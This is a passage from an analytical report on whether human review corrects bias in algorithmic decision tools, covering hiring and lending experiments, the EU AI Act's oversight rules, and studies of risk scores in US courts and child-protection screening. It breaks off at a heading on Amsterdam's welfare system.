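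The result on group-blind predictions is the most sensitive to its assumptions, because it depends on people updating their beliefs correctly. Ge and colleagues cite evidence that people often simply take a fixed weighted average of the algorithm's number and their own. The person in the earlier example expects averages of 75 and 65 when both groups really average 60. If she mixes 20% of her own estimate with 80% of the blind prediction, she arrives at 63 and 61. The gap falls from 10 points to 2, as it did with the aware prediction. If the true gap were 4 points, the blind prediction would still leave her with a gap of 2, while the aware one would leave a gap of 5.2.

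So a designer who wants a smaller gap should include group membership for a person who reasons by Bayes' rule and leave it out for a person who averages, even though both follow the advice and have the same mistaken beliefs. The designer can't use any theorem to determine which kind of person works at the bank.

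## Controlled experiments with people who oversee algorithms

In these experiments, researchers recruit people, give them cases to decide and randomly assign the advice each person sees. Two habits often appear. Automation bias is deferring too much to a machine's output despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it would help. A loan officer with a strong automation bias will follow the system's recommendations, so the loans will be as fair or discriminatory as the system is. An officer with a strong aversion will lend much as before, so the system's fairness will have little effect.

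Professional radiologists seem closer to aversion. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve their performance on average, although information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would avoid both mistakes, so the theorem of Gillis and colleagues on group-blind predictions doesn't describe these radiologists well. But the experiment measured accuracy, and people who are too sceptical of a prediction might be equally sceptical of it for every group.

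### The Joint Research Centre experiment

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals in hiring and banking would stop an AI system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They needed applicants whose real performance they could measure, so they first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, as a stand-in for a job. Each also received a loan of 100 units of an experimental currency, worth €4.30. The loan grew to 300 units, and the applicant chose how much to repay. On average, applicants completed 61 sums and repaid 108 units.

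The researchers then trained four models, two for hiring and two for lending, to predict which applicants would be in the top 30%. The "generic" models used age, education, income, a score from an interview questionnaire, gender and nationality. Both strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models used the same data except gender and nationality. Removing these two reduced accuracy in lending from 91.7% to 84.5%.

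The researchers left out two inputs only after trying a toolkit of published methods for reducing bias, which didn't give satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time. Their fair models therefore don't guarantee demographic parity, equal error rates or predictive parity. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women have a high income, a model that recommends everyone with a high income will recommend 50 men and 30 women, even if it has no information about gender. But the researchers told the professionals that relying on the fair system ensured they would not discriminate.

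In the main experiment, 1,411 HR and banking professionals chose between these applicants. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to see the fair system's advice and 477 to see the generic system's. Each professional picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. HR professionals earned money for each sum the applicant had solved correctly, and bankers received what the applicant had repaid.

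Before choosing, the professionals stated which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Those who received AI advice then saw the system's preferences in the same format, along with its grade for each applicant on each characteristic. The researchers warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, the professionals followed the two systems equally often, and neither very closely. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice, and those who received advice earned no more than those who didn't. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion.

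Even this weak influence changed whom professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men with otherwise similar profiles, although 51% had said they preferred men. The fair system removed the gap, while the generic system turned it into a preference for men. Professionals also favoured Germans when deciding alone, and the fair system did not reduce this bias. With the generic system, they discriminated against Italians as well as women, so human review failed to prevent that system from producing discriminatory choices.

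In the maths-test experiment by Gillis and colleagues, where the data favoured women, including gender narrowed the overall gap in ratings. The JRC's generic system instead pushed too far towards men. Whether leaving out gender helps seems to depend on which gender the data and the people favour.

The JRC's measure of bias compares applicants who match on education, age, income and interview score. It can't detect the disparity in the income example because it holds income constant. An employer could therefore reproduce the good result for gender and still hire far fewer women than men.

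### Did the professionals use the advice selectively?

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair system to favour candidates who fit their own preferences, and followed the generic system more often when its recommendations matched those preferences. That would be selective compliance, which the theorem of Ge and colleagues is meant to guard against. But the analysis by Gaudeul and colleagues gives this conclusion little support, because when they compared stated preferences with actual choices, preferences influenced choices to the same degree in all three groups.

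For example, suppose that, without AI, professionals who prefer men choose the man 60% of the time, and those who prefer women choose him 40% of the time. A system that favours men then raises both figures by 10 points, to 70% and 50%. Professionals who prefer men now agree with the system more often than their colleagues do, but only because they already chose men more often. If they were using the advice selectively, it would change their choices more than their colleagues' choices, perhaps raising their figure from 60% to 80% while the others stayed at 40%. The JRC's results look like the equal shift, though the study could have missed a small difference.

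The Commission's summary for the public is closer to the data. According to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the fair system reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate the influence of people's existing biases. Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that people might use an unbiased recommendation as a baseline from which to discriminate more precisely, but they found no sign of this.

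Other research has also found selective compliance. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands and tested for it in two. Among 904 citizens, people were more likely to follow a prediction when it matched a stereotype about the person's ethnic group. They did this as much with advice from human experts as with advice from algorithms. The paper also cites Green and Chen's (2019) work on criminal risk assessments as showing a pattern consistent with selective compliance.

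They did not find it among 1,345 civil servants. They ran that experiment shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used in checks on childcare benefits, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, a designer would need to know about recent news to predict how officials will use a tool.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The JRC's findings matter for law because the EU's AI Act relies on human oversight to protect people from high-risk systems. The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to "remain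 aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

The professionals who used the JRC's generic system had much of what is on this list. They had a warning about discrimination, a breakdown of each recommendation and complete freedom to ignore it, but they still chose fewer women and Italians than comparable men and Germans. This doesn't prove that Article 14 will fail. Oversight is meant to catch risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are met, and an employer could train its staff more thoroughly than is possible in an online experiment.

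Article 14 concerns people's ability to intervene but sets no standard for how much discrimination their intervention must prevent. A regulator could confirm that every requirement is met without learning whether applicants are better off. In workshops after the JRC experiment, fairness researchers and policymakers recommended checking the outcomes of decisions instead of only checking compliance with rules.

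Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers AI used in employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI that falls under product safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The rules apply to systems on the market or in service before the relevant date only if their designs change significantly afterwards. A private employer that installs a hiring tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore keep using it without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs do not change.

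### Recruiters who copy biased advice

The JRC's professionals used AI advice sparingly, but participants in an American experiment copied it almost exactly. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 members of the public to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates.

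Two of the résumés had names and club memberships that suggested a white man, and two suggested a Black, Asian or Hispanic man. A separate panel had rated the work histories, and the researchers used those with the most similar ratings. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check. Participants who didn't pick him had to choose two candidates of one race and one of the other, so the researchers could count how often white candidates were in the majority.

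Participants completed the first round alone. In the next three, which came in random order, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on the rates at which three real language models had favoured white candidates, and reversed those rates for some participants. In the table, the AI figures are the share of recommendations that favoured white candidates, and the figures for people are the estimated probability that they picked a majority of white candidates.

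| AI advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | People 49% | People 41% |
| Neutral | AI 50%, people 49% | AI 50%, people 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | AI 74%, people 75% | AI 77%, people 70% |
| Completely favours white candidates | AI 100%, people 90% | AI 100%, people 85% |
| Moderately favours the other group | AI 26%, people 25% | AI 24%, people 23% |
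| Completely favours the other group | AI 0%, people 9% | AI 0%, people 14% |

When the advice was neutral or moderately biased, the participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from it. They followed it slightly less closely only when it was completely biased.

The neutral advice satisfied demographic parity and equal opportunity, because it recommended one of two similarly qualified candidates from each group. The shortlists stayed balanced. But participants working alone had also chosen about equally from each group, so the experiment can't show whether neutral advice would correct a recruiter who starts out biased.

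Whether this was automation bias is also debatable. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so nothing on the page contradicted the recommendation, and participants could use it as a tie-breaker without choosing a worse candidate. Each person saw only one round of moderate bias and one of complete bias, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. The experiment shows that reviewers who are even-handed on their own can let discrimination through without any single decision looking like a mistake. It doesn't show that people will reject a better candidate because an AI recommends someone else.

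Doubting the AI only partly protected participants from its influence. Even those who said its recommendations were poor were 45% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only candidates from the other racial group. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations, which many employers use in bias training. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first can raise selection of candidates who don't fit racial stereotypes by 13%. None of the individual comparisons behind this figure was statistically significant, so it is at most a reason for further research.

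The results may differ from those of the JRC experiment because the JRC's professionals had more besides the advice on which to base their choices. Their applicants differed in income, education and interview scores, whereas the American participants chose between similar résumés in little time. If so, biased advice does most of its harm when applicants are closely matched. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments also differ in country, pay, profession and method of measurement.

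### Teachers who check an AI's marks

A good test of automation bias needs a case where the advice is clearly wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise already marked 5 out of 10 and asked them to mark it themselves. The teachers could see a list of which of the pupil's five answers were correct. Some saw four correct answers, worth 8 out of 10, and others saw one, worth 2. The researchers randomly attributed the mark of 5 to a colleague or to an AI system.

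Their outcome is the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the correct one. Despite its name, it measures accuracy rather than any formal criterion of fairness between groups, because it doesn't compare groups of pupils.

When the original mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were 1.38 points from the correct one if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.58 points away if they thought an AI had. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics raised the difference to 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.38-point gap. Goulas and colleagues emphasise the 22% figure, but the unadjusted difference is closer to 14%. When the original mark was too lenient, the gaps were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, and the difference was not statistically significant.

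Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign in any of their three experiments that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert. The Greek results suggest that whether people do so may depend partly on the direction of the error, since teachers were more willing to accept severity from a machine than from a person.

The error that remained under either label matters more than the label itself. The original mark was three points off, and teachers with the answers in front of them removed only about half of the error. Suppose an AI system marked one group of pupils three points too low and another three points too high. If teachers corrected its marks at the rates in this experiment, and their remaining errors ran in the original direction, more than half of the disparity would remain. The first group's marks would still be about 1.6 points too low and the second group's about 1.8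 points too high.

It is less clear why teachers deferred to the AI's harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's competence. Yet teachers on average rated the AI's ability below a colleague's, whether the mark was harsh or lenient. They also gave these ratings after marking, so the ratings may partly reflect a wish to justify the marks they gave.

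Some of the teachers' comments suggest a different idea of fairness. The teachers mentioned illness, learning difficulties and pupils whose own teachers had been absent. One asked how to mark a child who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. A teacher who raised that child's mark to keep her in school would do badly on the fairness gap, though many people would call the decision fair.

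### Showing people the system's bias

One possible remedy is to tell people how a system is biased while they are using it, but explanations don't always help. The JRC's professionals could see how much weight the generic system gave to gender, and its bias toward men still affected their choices. Wilson and colleagues cite Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2024) among studies showing that how well an explanation reduces over-reliance often depends on its type.

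Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a chart designed to reveal racial bias. They recruited 48 Americans without legal expertise, split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and asked them to grant or deny parole. They took the cases from the COMPAS data and edited the profiles so that criminal histories and reoffending rates were the same across race and sex.

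Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with both a recommendation and the chart. The order of these conditions varied. The simulated recommendations were right as often as wrong for every group, so they carried no useful information. The researchers generated the charts from random numbers, and the charts showed high bias half the time and low bias the other half.

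Daish and colleagues calculated the gap between groups on several measures for each participant, ignoring its direction. The gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates averaged 26.6 points when participants worked alone, 16.7 with a recommendation, and 11.1 with both a recommendation and the chart. The gap between men and women fell from 24.5 to 17.2 to 11.0. The changes across conditions were statistically significant for seven of the ten gaps. The researchers conclude that fairness explanations significantly reduced bias compared with unaided judgement, but were only marginally better than balanced AI advice.

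But the number of decisions could produce this pattern on its own. Someone who decides eight cases judges only four Black and four white candidates, so one extra mistake about either group can change the gap by 25 points. Participants were right 60% of the time on average. An unbiased person with that accuracy about everyone would, by chance alone, have an average gap of about 27 points over 8 cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The reported gaps are slightly smaller and fall in much the same way.

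Daish and colleagues say that a simulation they ran beforehand showed no significant problem from the unequal numbers, but that is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. An experiment with the same number of cases in each condition would resolve this. Until then, these results are weak evidence that either the charts or the balanced advice made anyone fairer.

Participants' average rating of the system's usability fell from 76 out of 100 when they worked alone to 65 with the charts. They correctly identified which group the supposed bias harmed only 60% of the time. Overall accuracy stayed close to 60% in all three conditions, which is unsurprising given that half the recommendations were wrong.

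### What the experiments leave out

Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in decisions to the advice rather than to the kind of employer that buys AI tools, which is harder to do with records of actual decisions. Researchers can also test systems that no company would sell, such as one that recommends only Black candidates. But an experiment can't separate the effects of factors that change together. The JRC's fair and generic systems differed in their inputs, their accuracy and what the researchers said about them. If professionals trusted the fair label but noticed that the advice was less accurate, the two effects could have cancelled out.

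The stakes were also small. HR professionals in the JRC experiment earned €6.00 on average and bankers €4.40, while each Greek teacher who completed the survey earned €0.50 for charity. Nobody lost a job or failed an exam because of the participants' decisions. Higher stakes might make reviewers more careful, but might also make them more willing to follow a system they could blame afterwards.

Repeated use of a tool could also make oversight better or worse. Each Greek teacher judged one erroneous mark, and the JRC's professionals made 12 choices without learning the outcomes. A recruiter who works with the same tool for a year may notice that it keeps recommending the same kind of person, or may stop reading the résumés. A randomised trial with judges came closer to normal working conditions because it involved real cases and defendants.

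The JRC's follow-up interviews offer some evidence about pressure from employers. In interviews and small-group workshops, 13 volunteers from the experiment, all professionals, thought aloud while repeating part of the task. Most were positive about using AI to analyse data, less positive about using it to guide decisions, and least positive about using it to draw out an applicant's softer qualities. They believed they could judge an individual case better than the system. They also wanted feedback on past decisions and clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

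More troubling for anyone relying on human oversight, they saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is. But the main experiment couldn't test what participants would do if their employer expected them to follow the system, because it had no managers and paid participants only for picking applicants who performed well.

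## Court and child-protection records

Judges and social workers override risk scores in cases that could put someone in jail or remove a child from home, and their agencies record the decisions. Researchers have studied such decisions for four American tools: one for sentencing in Virginia, two for bail (in Kentucky and in Dane County, Wisconsin), and one for screening child-protection calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

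As far as the studies describe them, designers built all four tools to predict an outcome, such as a new conviction, and none to meet a fairness criterion. The records therefore contain no case of a fairness guarantee failing in use, but they can show how overriding the tools changes the gaps between groups, which is how a guarantee would fail. Ge and colleagues came closest to testing a fairness-constrained algorithm in court, with a simulation on Virginia's data.

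### Missing outcomes and other aims

Courts observe reoffending only among the people they release. This selective labels problem can make overrides look less useful than they are. Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score and the tool recommends releasing all of them. The judge releases 60, of whom 12 reoffend, and overrides the tool to jail the other 40. An analyst who assumes that those 40 would also have reoffended at a rate of 20% will conclude that jail stopped only 8 of them from reoffending. But the judge may have jailed them for reasons missing from the data, such as a threat to a witness. If they would have reoffended at a rate of 40%, jail stopped 16, twice the analyst's estimate.

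Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a way to estimate how some of the defendants a judge jails would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and a different set of co-authors used it in 2018 research on bail. Where courts assign cases at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. If a strict judge releases 60 out of 100 defendants and 12 reoffend, while a lenient judge releases 80 out of 100 and 20 reoffend, the 20 extra releases led to 8 extra reoffenders. That suggests a reoffending rate of 40% among defendants whom the lenient judge would release and the strict one would jail. The method assumes that the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, and it gives no direct information about the 20 defendants whom both would jail.

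Because of this problem, studies often compare how often each group receives a given decision, sometimes among people with the same score, rather than error rates. These comparisons are closer to tests of demographic parity than of equalized odds.

An override also doesn't have to come from a mistaken prediction. A judge may think a defendant is likely to reoffend and still choose a light sentence, because judges ordinarily weigh deterrence and just punishment as well as risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. The problem is smaller in the 2018 bail research because the law allowed those judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

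Such figures can easily mislead, as in a study of Virginia sentencing announced by Tulane University (2024). When the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration, about 14% of offenders reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with 25.71% if the judge chose incarceration. The judges may have incarcerated people who were riskier than their scores suggested, so the gap does not show that they should have followed the tool.

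### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it set a goal of diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and in July 2002 it introduced a risk score statewide to identify whom to divert. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges changed their sentencing in response, but detected no resulting gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

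The score predicts a new felony conviction within three years by adding up points for factors including age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record. It does not use race. It covers people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences whom the state's sentencing guidelines would otherwise send to jail or prison. If a defendant scores below a cutoff, the cover sheet of the sentencing file has a tick next to "Recommended for Alternative Punishment".

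Judges are free to ignore the recommendation for a lighter sentence. In the working-paper version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report that fewer than half of the people with this recommendation got the lighter sentence. They quote one judge's comment on the tool, "I also don't go to psychics", and cite a survey in which 38% of Virginia judges said they relied primarily on their own experience.

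Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) estimates that Black defendants received sentences about 27% longer than others with the same risk score. The gap falls to 15% among people with the same guideline-recommended sentence, and to 12% among those who also had the same judge. It barely changed when the researchers added their own, more elaborate risk score, which included race as a predictor. So the gap doesn't seem to come from judges correcting the official score with accurate knowledge of how often each group reoffends.

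According to the working paper, some of this difference lies in how leniently judges treated people whom the tool did not recommend for diversion. Judges were about three percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants in this higher-risk group than white defendants with similar scores and guidelines. Among low-risk defendants, the difference was not statistically significant.

Judges had already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before the tool existed, so none of this establishes that it made sentencing less equal. To isolate the tool's effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in the racial gap after 2002 among defendants who were eligible for a score with the change among those who weren't. They found no sign of an effect statewide, though their estimates were also consistent with a 12% increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'.

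Stevenson and Doleac then looked at the half of judges whose decisions differed most between defendants just below and just above the cutoff. In these courts, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants', partly because of the scores and partly because judges were lenient towards white defendants with high scores. They call this a red flag but hesitate to generalise from it, because judges who respond strongly to a score may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

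Whether the racial gap in sentencing would have been larger if judges had always followed the tool depends on what someone decides should happen to defendants at each risk score. If every low-risk defendant gets no time behind bars, Black defendants' sentences rise by about 18% relative to white defendants', because Black defendants tend to have higher scores. If low-risk defendants who were facing prison get a year in jail instead, the increase is about 5%. If higher-risk defendants also get the average sentence for their score and guidelines, which removes any extra leniency towards white defendants, Black defendants' relative sentences fall by an estimated 7% or so. Neither of the last two figures is statistically distinguishable from zero.

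The results for age are clearer. Youth raises the score because young people reoffend more, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. After courts began using the tool, defendants under 23 became about 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older ones. If judges had always followed the tool, the increase would have been between 8 and 16 points, depending on the rule. Judges therefore shielded young people from much of the tool's effect. They presumably knew that young offenders often reoffend, so it seems wrong to count this leniency as a prediction error. Their leniency helps explain why the tool failed to reduce reoffending, since judges were reluctant to act on one of its best predictors.

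Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports a more positive-sounding result from over 50,000 convictions. The tool's recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, although racial bias persisted. This may be consistent with Stevenson and Doleac, who also found that people just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it. But sentences for higher-risk people grew longer, so total incarceration didn't fall.

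The main weakness of the same-score comparison is that judges see facts that aren't in the database. If those facts differ by race, they could explain some of the remaining 12%. Attributing every sentence to a judge is also misleading, because about 88% of felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, where a prosecutor may have negotiated a sentence that the judge only approved.

### Bail in Kentucky

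Virginia introduced the score and the recommendation together. Kentucky's judges already had risk scores when the state added a recommendation in 2011, so Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could study the recommendation separately from the score.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how the score worked. It was based on twelve questions, none about race. A defendant got seven points for a new charge while another case was pending, two for lacking a verified local address or a year's residence in the area, and one for a prior felony conviction. Judges saw only whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24).

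In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. In the months before, 90% of cases had fallen into these two risk levels, but judges had released the defendant without money bail in only 32% of them.

Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants at these levels were about equally likely to avoid money bail. Afterwards, white defendants were 10 percentage points more likely to avoid it. Albright used high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, to estimate what would have happened without the recommendation. By this estimate, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

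Black defendants had higher scores on average, so they would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to avoid money bail even if judges had always followed the tool's recommendation. Judges' overrides widened the gap to 9.3 points, nearly three times as large.

Albright attributes most of this to differences between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation. Such a gap can arise even if each judge treats similar defendants alike. Suppose one county has 90 white and 10 Black low-risk defendants, and its judge waives money bail for 60% of each group. Another county has 50 of each, and its judge waives money bail for 30% of each group. Across both counties, 49% of white defendants avoid money bail, compared with 35% of Black defendants.

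Albright suggests that a recommendation shifts some of the blame from the judge to the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime, and that judges may feel less protected by this in more racially mixed places. This explanation fits the pattern, but the court data don't record what judges were worried about.

The main threat to the study is that the 2011 law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 81% of cases. Accounting for this lowers the recommendation's overall effect near the cutoff from 7.6 points to 6.2, but the racial difference could still partly reflect judges considering risk levels for the first time. In a revised version, Albright (2025) puts the effect on cases near the cutoff at 30–40%, down from 50%, and the abstract and introduction no longer mention the racial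 result. The racial result deserves more caution than the finding that recommendations affect judges' decisions.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

Both studies rely on the assumption that nothing else changed in a way that affected only some defendants. A trial in Dane County avoided this assumption by randomising whether judges received a risk score in each bail case. The score came from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known American tool that combines nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise analyses of the trial by Imai and co-authors (2023) and Ben-Michael and co-authors (2025), and describe it as the first randomised field trial of algorithmic risk assessment in judicial decisions.

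When judges had the score, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Yet their false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly from those in cases without the score, overall or across gender and race. These findings are compatible because a judge who would have released most of the same people anyway can agree with the tool in 70% of cases while being influenced by it in very few.

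The trial is good evidence against a large overall effect, but weaker evidence about race. It covered 1,891 cases, and the main outcomes occurred in about 30% of them. If half the defendants were Black and half white, with equal numbers in each arm, the margin of error on a change in the racial gap would be about 8 percentage points either way, by a rough calculation. An uneven split would make it wider. That margin is as large as the racial difference Albright found in Kentucky, so the trial could have missed an effect of that size.

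Ben-Michael and co-authors also compared the tool's recommendations with the decisions of judges working alone. The tool misclassified more defendants and had a higher false positive rate, meaning it recommended cash bail unnecessarily more often. Overriding this tool was often the right decision.

The quality of overrides also depends on who makes them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) used the random assignment of cases to compare 62 bail judges with an algorithm, and found that some judges did better than the algorithm. They then collected details from case reports to see what those judges were responding to. The more successful judges were significantly less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The less successful judges were significantly more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which isn't a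 particularly good predictor of misconduct.

These findings are about accuracy, and with only 62 judges they are suggestive at best, but they bear indirectly on fairness. A judge who jails people for living in another state harms whichever group is more likely to live out of state, and gains little safety by doing so. Jailing people over a violent charge might also widen a gap between groups, but the judge could at least defend the decision by pointing to the risk.

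The wider literature is inconclusive. Lawson and co-authors (2024), cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that risk tools affected racial or ethnic groups differently, but they also found few high-quality studies.

### Child-protection calls in Allegheny County

When someone phones Allegheny County's hotline about possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given most calls a score from 1 to 20. The score combines predictions of whether a child will be placed outside the home and whether someone will report the child again. If the predicted risk of placement is high enough, a worker who wants to close the case needs a supervisor's approval.

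*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova) compares 12,680 calls from before the county began using the tool with 10,946 from afterwards, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate. It also calculates what would have happened if the county had investigated only the highest-scoring calls, keeping the total number of investigations the same. The table gives the share of calls that led, or would have led, to an investigation.

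| | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls involving a Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| Other calls | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Gap | 9 points | 9 points | 15 points |
| Poorer neighbourhoods | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhoods | 61% | 57% | 54% |
| Gap | 5 points | 1 point | 11 points |

Workers used the tool. The share of calls they investigated rose from 65% to 77% when the predicted placement risk was high enough to require a supervisor's approval, and fell from 61% to 49% for other calls. But the racial gap stayed the same, and in both comparisons it was much smaller than under the tool alone. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that keeping people in the loop can reduce disparities.

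The figures support a weaker conclusion. Suppose workers had followed the tool in 60% of calls and investigated a random 57% of the rest. They would have investigated 62% of calls involving a Black child and 53% of others, the same rates as they actually did. Anyone who follows a score loosely will tend to shrink the gap it produces, even if they haven't noticed any unfairness.

At any given score, the odds of an investigation were about 50% higher if a call involved a Black child, both before and after the tool arrived. Similarly, in Virginia, Black defendants got longer sentences than others with the same score. Yet Allegheny's workers produced a smaller racial gap than their tool would have, because its scores differed so much by race and the workers didn't follow them closely.

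A technical fault provides better evidence that workers were exercising judgement. For some calls, the system wrongly read parts of a family's history as zero, so workers saw an incorrect score, though they could still look up the correct records. When the displayed score was too low, they investigated more often than in other calls with the same true score, and the county was more likely to offer services to the families they investigated or to reopen an earlier case. Workers had apparently recognised risks that the displayed score missed.

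Workers may have been worse at resisting false alarms. When the system wrongly required a supervisor's approval to close a case, they seemed more likely to investigate, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead anywhere. But this happened in only 41 cases, too few to be sure.

The main threat to this part of the study is that the fault was not random. Calls with incorrect scores may have differed from the rest in ways that workers would have noticed anyway. The comparison of disparities lacks another county to show what would have happened without the tool. The estimate of the tool's effect on the racial gap is also imprecise, as it is compatible with either a fall of more than a third or a rise of almost half in the relative odds of investigation for Black children.

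These records also lack outcomes, because the county learns whether a family needed help mainly when it investigates. Nobody can tell from them whether the smaller gap meant fewer needless investigations of Black families or more children left in danger. It is also unclear which group a gap harms, since an investigation can frighten an innocent family or bring help to a child who needs it.

### Why the results differ

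Fogliato and colleagues note that their findings differ from research on bail. This is partly because the studies make different comparisons. Overriding a tool can look harmful or helpful depending on whether officials who do so are compared with officials who have no tool or with officials who always follow one.

| Gap | Officials with the tool, compared with officials before the change | Officials with the tool, compared with always following it |
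|---|---|---|
| Virginia, race | No clear change statewide; wider among the most responsive judges | Depends on the rule |
| Virginia, age | Wider | Narrower |
| Kentucky, race | Wider | Wider |
| Allegheny County, race | No clear change | Narrower |

The position of the cutoff explains some of the contrast between Kentucky and Allegheny County. Kentucky recommended leniency in about 90% of cases. When nearly everyone in both groups gets the same recommendation, following it can't produce much of a gap between them, so judges who override it have more room to widen the gap than to narrow it. The hypothetical rule in Allegheny selects the top 57% of calls for investigation, which puts the cutoff near the middle of the range, where a difference in scores can separate the groups much more. If Kentucky had recommended leniency for only half of its defendants, its judges might have affected the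 gap more like Allegheny's call workers did.

Geography may also matter. Albright traces most of the racial difference to judges in different places responding differently. Allegheny has one hotline for the whole county, so a Black family doesn't get a less responsive call worker because of where it lives. A study of a single office can't detect this kind of disparity, which a statewide policy may create.

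Officials' reasons for overriding the score also matter. Virginia's judges were lenient towards young defendants, whom the score penalised, which narrowed the gap. They were also more lenient towards white defendants, whose scores were already lower, which reinforced the score's effect. To predict the effect of discretion, a designer therefore needs to know which groups the score disadvantages and whether officials tend to favour those groups.

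Differences in information and time are another possible explanation. Allegheny's workers heard the call and could check a family's records, while judges typically make bail decisions in a few minutes. The studies cover too few sites, with too many differences between them, to separate these explanations. The results may not last even in Allegheny. Many of the workers had learned to read case records before the tool existed, and Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people who started the job after it arrived would be as good at catching its errors.

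## Case reports: welfare checks and school assignment

The designers of the court and child-protection tools mainly wanted accurate predictions. Officials in three other cities tried to build a value into the system, but none of the cities got what it intended. Amsterdam wanted to spread wrongful welfare investigations evenly, Boston wanted to balance neighbourhood children against everyone else, and San Francisco wanted to integrate its schools.

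Case reports like these show that a kind of failure can happen, and sometimes how, but not how often, because systems that work without trouble rarely attract journalists or economists. Amsterdam is a partial exception, though it is only one city. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked the city for its documents in January 2023, before the pilot, so the pilot's failure wasn't the reason it chose the case.

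### Amsterdam's Smart Check

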